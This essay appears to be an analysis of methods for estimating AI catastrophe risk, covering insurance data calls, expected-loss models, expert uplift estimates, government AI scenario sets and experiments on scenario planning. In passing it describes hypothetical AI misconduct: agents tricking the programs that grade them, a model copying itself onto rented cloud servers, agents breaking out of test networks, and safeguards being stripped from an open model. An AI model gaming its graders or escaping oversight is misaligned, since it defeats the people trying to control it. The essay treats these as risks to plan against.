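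In the scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over the data centres of Ashburn, Virginia, while malware they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider. The form specifies three damage zones and a recovery timetable, in which a quarter of the cloud service returns after 18 hours and the last quarter after a week. An insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings in the zones or depend on the provider, and add up what it would owe them.

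The insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion for the cyberattack. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, came to $1.5 billion. Both totals cover only insured losses and omit small insurers and legal liability. But the Ashburn total may be too high for a single attack. Under the form's instructions, each insurer assumes the failure of whichever cloud provider would cause it the largest loss. If two insurers choose different providers, the total combines outages that would not happen together.

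Insurers can evidently estimate the losses from an event that has never happened if someone describes it in enough detail. The data call provides no evidence that they can estimate its probability, because the Treasury tells them to assume that the attack happens. To estimate how often large cyber losses might occur, the Federal Insurance Office runs a simulation tool thousands of times on a synthetic set of policies.

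Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommend a similar data call for AI. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond to the terrorism survey and that the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. They expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism survey can't support that claim, since insurers would fill in the form the same way for a likely attack and an absurd one. They also note that insuring against terrorism looked hopeless in 2001 and is now a thriving business. But once an insurer has paid its deductible, the government covers 80% of its remaining losses from a large attack, so it is easier to sell the insurance without knowing how likely an attack is.

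### How the expected loss is calculated

The mathematics in *Dark Speculation* builds on the compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Let N be the number of catastrophes in a given period, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the loss from each. The total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

Both the number of catastrophes and the size of each loss are random. Catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and the arrival of one does not make the next more or less likely. If the average loss from a catastrophe is L, the expected loss per year is

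λ × L.

With several kinds of catastrophe, the analyst calculates this product for each kind and adds up the results.

Suppose one known harm, a failure of AI software at a large cloud provider, occurs 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years on average, and costs $5 billion each time. Its expected cost is 0.02 × $5 billion = $0.1 billion a year. Scenario writers then imagine an AI agent that spreads through banks' software and stops payments for a week. Underwriters estimate that this would happen 0.005 times a year, or once every 200 years on average, and cause a loss of $80 billion. This adds 0.005 × $80 billion = $0.4 billion, which brings the total expected cost to $0.5 billion a year. An analyst who used only past events would have reported $0.1 billion, a fifth of that total.

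The imagined harm has an even larger effect on the year-to-year variation in losses. If each kind of catastrophe always causes the same loss L, its yearly losses have a variance of λL². Including the payments failure raises the standard deviation of the yearly loss from about $0.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Yet the chance that neither catastrophe happens in a given decade is 78%, compared with 82% if the payments failure were impossible. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about which analyst was right.

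Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who informally includes some imagined harms. If she includes a quarter of the expected loss from the payments failure, she reports $0.2 billion a year and misses $0.3 billion. But they measure what she misses against the speculators' own estimate, so their result that speculation does better depends on the underwriters' figures being roughly right.

### Counting events that have not happened

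We can add up expected losses in this way only if no event is counted twice. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that probability theory requires events that can be described and don't overlap. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems for counting the harms of drugs, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Suppose the writers produce a second story, in which the agent reaches the banks through a different software supplier. If the underwriters treat it as a new harm with the same figures, the total rises from $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion. If it describes the same harm, the total should stay at $0.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues' formula for the non-speculating analyst's error averages the stories within each category of harm and then adds up the categories, so its result depends on how someone draws the categories. Averaging can also make the total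 too low. If the two suppliers are separate routes into the banks, the second makes a payments failure more likely, but averaging leaves out that added probability.

The detail that helps underwriters estimate a loss makes its probability harder to estimate. One scenario in an earlier terrorism survey was a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. An insurer needs to know the location to work out which of its customers would claim, but the probability of a bomb there at that moment is practically zero. It is more useful to estimate the probability of a wider class of events, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities. Carpenter and colleagues do not specify which parts of a scenario should count towards the probability estimate, so two underwriters could agree about everything in the scenario and still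 give very different probabilities because they had different classes of events in mind.

### Whether the figures can be trusted

Underwriters have some basis for estimating how large losses would be. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* argues that a cyberattack or an epidemic does kinds of damage that insurers already have to value in scenarios without AI. Underwriters have much less basis for estimating how often losses would occur. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that data on the frequency and size of AI losses, which all pricing requires, is missing.

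Carpenter and colleagues recognise that nobody can check an estimate of a loss that hasn't happened, so they add an error term to each estimate and assume that the errors average out to zero. That assumption would be reasonable if some underwriters guessed too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. The errors are much less likely to cancel if the underwriters all read the same vivid story and rely on the same few studies, because further rounds would then repeat the same error. This part of the model also has no error term for frequency, which is harder to estimate than the size of a loss.

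Adding imagined harms can even make the total less accurate. If the true rate of the payments failure is 0.0005 a year, a tenth of the underwriters' estimate, its expected cost is $0.04 billion and the true total is $0.14 billion. The analyst who ignored the failure was then wrong by $0.04 billion, and the speculators by $0.36 billion. If the true rate is 0.01, the true total is $0.9 billion and the speculators are closer. As long as the figure for the known harm is correct and there are no other harms, including an imagined harm improves the total only if its estimated cost is less than twice its true cost, so any underestimate helps. Nobody can tell whether an estimate is below that limit when the event is expected only once in 200 years.

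Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Such speculation improves the list of harms, but it does not necessarily improve the estimate of total risk. They acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events, familiar plots or harms they understand, and that these biases may keep the estimate from approaching the true risk. They recommend varied teams of writers, but expect some events to remain beyond anyone's imagination. They also warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not yet imagined.

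Carpenter and colleagues prove that there is a best point for an agency to stop writing stories, though it may never reach that point. The agency should write another story as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it. To apply this rule, the agency has to estimate the value of a story nobody has thought of yet, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that this expectation could easily change.

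### The paper's other limits

The Poisson model treats catastrophes as independent, but Carpenter and colleagues expect real ones to cluster. Several attacks may follow the discovery of one software flaw, and a damaged power grid can disrupt financial markets. If the yearly rates are right, clustering doesn't change the average loss, but it makes the worst years worse, and those years can bankrupt an insurer. The procedure also excludes, by design, harms that build up gradually.

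Publishing the stories also has risks. Malicious people could learn from them, and an AI system with aims of its own might choose a harm that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, but this would make it harder for people to pool what they know.

The model also assumes a policymaker who is indifferent to risk. Such a person would consider a certain loss of $0.4 billion every year and a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing $80 billion equally bad. Most governments would probably fear the second more, so the expected loss alone is a poor guide to how much they should spend on prevention. Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the full procedure, and they say the best way to find out whether it has any value is to run it.

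### Starting from harms that already happen

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, avoid some of these problems by starting with crimes that people already commit without AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate a baseline for the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Experts then estimate how these figures would change if the attackers had an AI model with a particular score on a capability test. The resulting increase in damage is the model's uplift.

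Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The baseline damage is 20 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year. If the AI model raises each group's attempts to 15 a year and the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $48 million a year, an uplift of $28 million.

Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses. A regulator could compare the result with a fixed limit, as in aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent safe flight to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The estimates are also easier to refute than those for a rare catastrophe, because a model that predicts ten times the damage must be wrong somewhere if recorded losses don't visibly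 rise.

The method still depends heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues say there is too little data on harm caused with AI to validate such models properly. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models nine types of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one of them. Language models produced the estimates for the others, and one expert checked these for implausible values. For an AI system that escapes human control, there are no recorded cases from which to calculate a baseline. An earlier paper by Murray and others, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), accepts that first estimates of such risks have to rely heavily on experts.

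However many experts a survey asks, it still has to define what they should estimate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds of questions. The experts estimated how likely each type of AI risk was to cause harm of different severities over five years. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was first $10 billion, but a pilot test showed that existing estimates already put current damage above that. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" category at $10 billion, so a loss between the two, such as an $80 billion payments failure, would fit into neither category.

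## Scenario planning for advanced AI

In Carpenter and colleagues' proposal, underwriters give each imagined harm a probability and a price. Scenario planners usually avoid this because of deep uncertainty, a state in which people cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or cannot even list the outcomes. Instead, they build several contrasting futures and judge a plan by how well it does in each.

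### The procedure

Planners start from a decision. Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to run its hospitals' software on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Its planners list the forces that could affect the result, such as the pace of AI progress, the price of chips, the age of the population and the law on publishing models. They then pick the few that are both highly uncertain and consequential. The ageing of the population matters a great deal to hospitals, but demographers can predict it fairly well, so it would be the same in every scenario.

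Next, the planners combine different outcomes of the chosen forces into contrasting futures and write a story about each. They look for where the ministry's plan fails in each story and revise it. Last, they name early signs that each future is arriving, like the triggers Sarma and colleagues recommend. Scenario planning tests whether the ministry has the right plan, while a crisis game would test whether its staff could carry out the plan under pressure.

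The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* are a practical example of scenario planning for advanced AI. In *Advanced AI*, the paper version of the same set, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) say they want to inform decisions under deep uncertainty. They wrote for policymakers in general, so each reader has to choose which decision to use the scenarios for.

### Five futures with two endings each

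The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, though its published tables list only 22. It cut these to nine by removing causes, such as a public backlash, that work mainly through other factors, and effects, such as job losses, that mostly follow from them. It then turned each of the nine into a true-or-false statement. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Another is true if at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development.

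Nine true-or-false statements can combine in 2^9 = 512 ways. The team looked for pairs and triples of values that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. This is much quicker than reading all 512 combinations, because ruling out one pair removes a quarter of them (128). For example, the team removed every future with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because it assumed that governments would not give AI that much priority without the rapid gains automation would bring. It then used judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

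Twenty experts without direct ties to the industry commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the plots. In the first version, the arms race led to war. Experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published scenario includes both endings.

Readers see a simpler map with two axes. One runs from gradual progress to fast progress, in which AI automates much of its own development. The other runs from centralised development, with one dominant developer, to decentralised development, with several competing ones. There are five core scenarios:

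- In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and becomes a useful but narrow tool.
- In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and come to control the market.
- In Diplomacy, a major incident slows the largest training runs.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China back competing national efforts.
- In Take-off, automated research leads to superintelligence.

Two axes have only four corners, so they cannot have generated five scenarios by themselves.

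In Plateau, for example, developers run short of good training data, and agents learn to trick the programs that grade them. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, "A bright winter", the new agent is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and people carry on using small, cheap models. In another, "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble succeeds. A rival publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, and in December 2027 a research collective removes the model's safeguards. Ransomware attacks then overwhelm retailers and local governments, and the major powers ban the open publication of models above a certain size.

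The health ministry's plan works well in the bright winter, because good models are cheap and run on a hospital's own computers. In the mayhem ending, hospitals are a target of the attacks, and the new law may cut off their supply of better models. In Big AI, the United States moves towards restricting open models after a series of deepfake crises, so the ministry may have few to choose from. A sturdier plan might still use open-weight models, but with better backups and software that can switch to a commercial model. It would cost more than the original plan, and in the bright winter the ministry would have paid for protection it didn't need.

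The same stories also suggest early signs that a scenario is unfolding. The ministry could watch for someone stripping the safeguards from a powerful open model without making it less capable, or for a large training run that makes agents much more reliable. Signs can also count against a scenario. Plateau assumes that agents lose track during long tasks, but METR found that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50% (cited in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026). This is strong evidence against the assumption for programming, but weaker evidence against it for other work.

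### The British, Canadian and OECD sets

The UK government wanted AI scenarios that would give all its departments a common starting point. The first set, published as the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts chose five critical uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, shortlisted 13, and had experts vote for the final five. For the June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from AI adoption, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote every scenario. It gave no likelihoods, and it left out anything the UK government might do so that departments can test a policy against a future the policy has not already changed.

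The Department of Health and Social Care has used the scenarios to look for weak points in its current strategies. It treated advanced AI as a certainty because its main question was how the country would use and govern the technology. It therefore kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two in which progress slows. This is a sensible way to explore how rapid change would affect hospitals, but it would not reveal which strategies fail if AI never becomes good enough.

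Canada's exercise had the narrower purpose of making security officials think about dangers they were neglecting. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the government's Privy Council Office in March 2025 for about 30 people. The background paper combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition to produce 30 futures. The organisers chose five of these, favouring extreme ones because officials tend to ignore them. Three of the five feature a superintelligence, and in two of those, people control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider such control highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon, but they included these two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome.

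The number of scenarios of a given kind therefore doesn't show how likely that kind is. But the recommendations rely on a judgement of likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. The argument is good at 5% but would fail at one in a billion, so making it requires at least a rough lower limit on the probability.

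The scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, differ on a single question, which is how AI progress will change. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The team drew on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, and scored AI in each future on abilities such as language, creativity and handling objects. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four futures and assigned no probabilities. According to a summary on the page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the work contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of AI risks.

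These sets differ on how little progress is plausible. The OECD's slowest future leaves AI in 2030 roughly where it was in 2025, and CIGI's set also includes a stall, though one described as unlikely. In the British set, the lowest score for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so an official who used only those scenarios would never test a plan against a stall. The OECD's scenarios allow that test but contain much less about who controls AI or whether countries cooperate.

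### Choosing a plan without probabilities

After testing several plans, officials still have to choose one. In this invented example, they have scored three plans in three futures:

| Plan | Slow progress | Middling progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The regret of a plan in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any plan achieves there. If progress is slow, the best score is A's 10, so the regrets of A, B and C are 0, 7 and 3. If progress is middling, the best score is C's 7, and the regrets are 3, 1 and 0. If progress is fast, the best score is B's 9, and the regrets are 9, 0 and 3. An official who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose C, whose regret is never more than 3. C is therefore the robust strategy, even though it scores best only in the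 middling future.

Now suppose the officials have good reason to give slow progress a probability of 90% and the other two futures 5% each. The expected scores of A and C are

A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.2

C: 0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 7 + 0.05 × 6 = 6.95.

B scores only 3.45. A is now the best plan on average, and an official who still chooses C gives up 2.25 points for protection against the other two futures. That could be reasonable if a score of 0 would be a disaster, or if nobody has much confidence in the 90%. If the figure is sound and the officials care about the average, ignoring it would lead them to a worse choice.

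Officials may not need a precise estimate of the probability of slow progress. If the two faster futures are equally likely, A has a higher expected score than C only when that probability is above 60%. Officials who disagree about whether it is 20% or 50% can still agree that C is better than A, but a disagreement about whether it is 50% or 90% affects which option they prefer.

The result of the regret rule also depends on which futures are in the table. If the officials drop slow progress, as the health department did, the largest regrets for A, B and C become 9, 1 and 3, and B becomes the choice. Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose, with all three futures in the table, someone proposes plan D, which scores 0, 0 and 16. It raises the best score under fast progress, so the largest regrets of A, B, C and D become 16, 7, 10 and 10, and B replaces C as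 the choice. Officials who use this rule to avoid stating probabilities therefore get a result that depends on which plans and futures they include.

### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

These scenarios don't specify what a government would need to be able to do. In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce proposed filling this gap with capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security. Their paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, defines a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power.

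In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials don't need to know how probable this is to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the machines down.

In the first of the method's three stages, planners build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three either-or axes, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. In the second stage, they rate every capability in every scenario by asking whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether the response would fail without it, how much it would help and what damage it might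 do to others.

Finally, the government picks a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, and it counts scenarios rather than using the regrets calculated above. An insurance rule uses only the worst scenarios and favours capabilities with no substitute. The government can change its rule without repeating the ratings.

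The researchers tried this on 13 of their 65 capabilities. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two for each case, and treat the results as an illustration. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so the response could fail if any one was missing. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment ranked first at 32%. A government that developed only the widely useful capabilities could therefore coordinate well but still be unable to stop the model.

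Mengesha and colleagues intend their method to correct a fault in British planning. The UK's risk register and the security assessment behind it require every risk to have a likelihood estimate. The assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. The register covers acute emergencies, while Britain treats AI as a chronic risk and covers it in the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that these rules exclude, by definition, the hard-to-anticipate scenarios that AI will bring. They think *AI Scenarios 2030* has the opposite weakness because it explores many possible worlds but gives too little attention to action.

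The criticism of the register is strongest on the short horizon and the need for an estimate. The minimum likelihood probably matters less because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above it. Their historical example also supports a slightly different point, that the likelihood ranking identified roughly the right danger but the preparations covered only one version of it. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was Covid-19, and the preparations had not allowed for spread by people without symptoms. A list of capabilities that help in many versions of a danger would be a good correction.

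The method still leaves the problem of how to weight the scenarios. A capability that helps in cyberattacks will rank higher if the library contains more cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 American planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. They accept that a library without explicit weights has implicit ones. Their own scenarios fit the British Take-Off future better than Slow Burn, the mildest of the five, so a government that expects slow progress should treat the ranking with caution.

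### What the axes leave out

When planners choose the axes, they also decide which surprises can appear in their scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) crosses AI progress with the development of workers' skills to produce four futures. A war that cuts off the supply of chips could enter this set only as a detail of one scenario, so planners could finish the exercise without comparing a world with chips to one without them.

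The Centre for Future Generations could reply that it chose its method to get beyond two axes. Its two axes summarise a set of scenarios built from nine factors, and its writers could bring back factors they had removed. For example, they removed a Chinese move against Taiwan because it acts mainly through other factors, but one of the endings includes an invasion of Taiwan.

More factors allow more surprising scenarios, but they also leave planners with hundreds of combinations to discard, and the surprising ones can be discarded too. One of the centre's rules removes futures that have both a clear front-runner and an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. The centre reasoned that the two could not both be true, but by its own definitions they could be if the front-runner were Chinese. The rule therefore seems to exclude a future in which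 a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone else, which a Western government would presumably want to consider.

The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought such futures unlikely. An official who used the set to test a ban on these models would see the harm the ban might prevent but much less of what would be lost. The closest scenario in the set is the bright winter, where the open models are mostly small or old.

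Scenarios can leave out surprises, so the Government Office for Science adds them later. It advises officials to test their plans against three types of shock: a policy that fails, a trend that stops and an event that nobody expected. One of its examples is that safety checks on AI might fail because nobody can test a general intelligence in all its possible uses. These shocks do not have to lie on any of the scenarios' axes, but participants have to think of them.

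Mengesha and colleagues concede that their axes limit what they can find and that another team would have chosen different ones. They defend their method by noting that they state the axes openly. A critic can then identify a missing axis and build scenarios along it, which is hard to do when planners have picked their scenarios by instinct. This works best when the critics are new to the subject, but the field is small. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and advised on the British ones, so agreement among the three sets is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

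## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Companies adopted scenario planning long before researchers tested it. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, said they used it. Three decades later, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement and found only three (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues still described such experiments as "extremely rare" in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023). They cited a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios and said researchers had tested few of them.

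Better judgement can mean several things. After a scenario workshop about AI agents that break out of test networks, a ministry's officials might think of more ways for a break-out to happen, feel less sure of their current plan, choose a better safeguard, or give more accurate probabilities. A workshop could improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

### Confidence and breadth of thought

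Advocates often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, but two experiments gave conflicting results. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, business students estimated ranges for quantities such as a firm's future market share, then widened them after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment, psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The forecasts spanned five decades and covered quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may conflict because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew their subject better.

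Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts making real recommendations. American transport agencies deciding what to build for the next 30 years invited company heads, transport executives and government planners to one-day workshops. The experts judged 16 possible investments at a state transport department and 15 at an ocean port. For each, they said whether the agency should make the investment and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and again after discussing them all.

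At the port, 69% of the 285 judgements changed between the first and last answers, but average confidence was 81% both times. At the state department, 55% of the 343 judgements changed. The number marked "highly certain" went from 158 to 157, while recommendations against an investment rose from 69 to 94. The experts changed their minds about particular projects without becoming more or less sure overall. There was no control group, so some of them might have changed their answers after any day of discussion.

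Derbyshire and colleagues count this as a failure to reproduce Schoemaker's result, and report that their own attempt also failed. But the studies measured different things. A person can widen their estimated range for market share and still be sure that a port needs a new rail line. Lower confidence is also an improvement only if the person was overconfident.

There is less evidence that scenarios broaden people's thinking. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and an uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies, but one version presented scenarios and the other presented forecasts. Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, so the scenarios did not lead people to consider a wider range of strategies, but they did lead people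 to pay more attention to the worst futures.

### What people choose

Gong and colleagues found that people with scenarios chose robust strategies, which do well across the full range of uncertainties, significantly more often than people with forecasts. They attribute the difference largely to the extra attention that people with scenarios paid to worst cases. This is the most direct evidence that scenarios have the effect planners want. Whether the robust strategies were the better choices still depends on how likely the bad futures were.

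*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. A manager with this bias might buy a monitor described as stopping 90% of break-outs but reject the same monitor if it were described as missing 10%. Meissner and Wulf also report that scenario planning had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional strategy tools, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People may well feel they have decided well after an elaborate procedure, so the framing result is stronger evidence.

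The transport experts chose more flexible investment strategies after the scenarios. In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that type. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. The questionnaire pointed out which strategies were more flexible, and this may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the change is probably less certain than the test suggests.

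A single scenario can pull people towards whatever works in that scenario. Each transport expert spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. When experts at the port changed their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group had found the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all changed judgements. Part of this effect may come from experts trying to be consistent, because they answered the questionnaire just after voting on the same investments. The result is still a reason to be cautious about briefing officials with one vivid story, such as *AI 2027*, and asking them straight afterwards what the government should do.

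Managers who consider several scenarios can still base a decision on just one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how managers at the delivery company UPS considered four futures. The scenario of a deregulated global market convinced them to invest in shops, and in 2001 UPS bought a chain with more than 3,500. The article presents this as an example of the power of scenario planning. The example shows that a scenario can change a decision, but betting on one future out of four is quite different from looking for a strategy that would work across them.

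### The conjunction fallacy

The case against scenarios is that they can distort judgements of probability. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman showed that people easily make this error when a plausible cause is added to the description of an event.

In one experiment, 115 undergraduates were told about a man picked at random from a health survey. They were asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Most (58%) chose the second answer, although every man it describes also fits the first. In another version, the second answer said instead that a different man was over 55, and the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the longer description feel right.

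Professional forecasters made a similar error. At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Estimates averaged 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

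Tversky and Kahneman explain that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred. If the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, its diplomatic relations with the United States would quite probably have broken down. That high probability raises people's estimate that both events would happen, even though the invasion was unlikely.

The forecasters' answers are partly defensible because each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Those who were asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, their estimate of 0.14% was too low, and the story supplied a possible cause they had missed, as Kahn wanted scenarios to do. Missing information can't explain the heart-attack answers, though, because those students saw both statements side by side.

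Both effects could occur in the same workshop. A story about an open gateway may remind officials of a real weakness and also lead them to overestimate the chance of a break-out through it. An organiser could check by asking the officials to estimate the probability of any break-out and of the break-out in the story. If the second figure is higher, the officials have committed the fallacy.

Scenarios can also make people underestimate a harm. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge probability from scenarios rate an outcome reached by a series of likely steps above an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A workshop that writes up one of ten unlikely escape routes may therefore overestimate the chance of that route and still underestimate the overall chance of an escape. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome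 is feasible and help set bounds on probabilities, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Schoemaker suspected that scenario planning made use of this error. On his account, people who are too sure of one future take the other scenarios more seriously than they should, and so arrive at wider and more realistic ranges. His explanation depends on this widening, which Derbyshire and colleagues could not reproduce, and they think the evidence against it is growing.

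### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years scoring experts' political forecasts, had experts imagine many futures by working through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. These results come from Tetlock's book on political judgement, as summarised by the economics website Econlib (2006).

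Tetlock's explanation, as Econlib quotes it, is that each path becomes vivid as the expert explores it, and keeping the other possibilities in mind becomes "increasingly taxing". An expert might imagine Quebec leaving Canada, the maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta exploring ties with the United States, raising the probability of each story in turn but forgetting to lower the rest.

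An organiser could make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by 1.58, so that an outcome the expert had put at 40% would drop to about 25%. This wouldn't correct the individual figures if some scenarios had gained more probability than others. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Specialists with a flexible style of thinking, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were the worst affected, although they otherwise forecast better than people committed to one big theory. The theorists avoided the error because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

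Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy on that question. The same exercise might have helped experts on the Soviet Union in 1988. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, which is a stronger reason than the loss of accuracy on Canada to distrust probabilities given straight after a scenario exercise.

### The forecasting tournament

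Tetlock later helped test a kind of scenario training on a much larger scale, with a more favourable result. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of a competition sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The competition scored 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second. These questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

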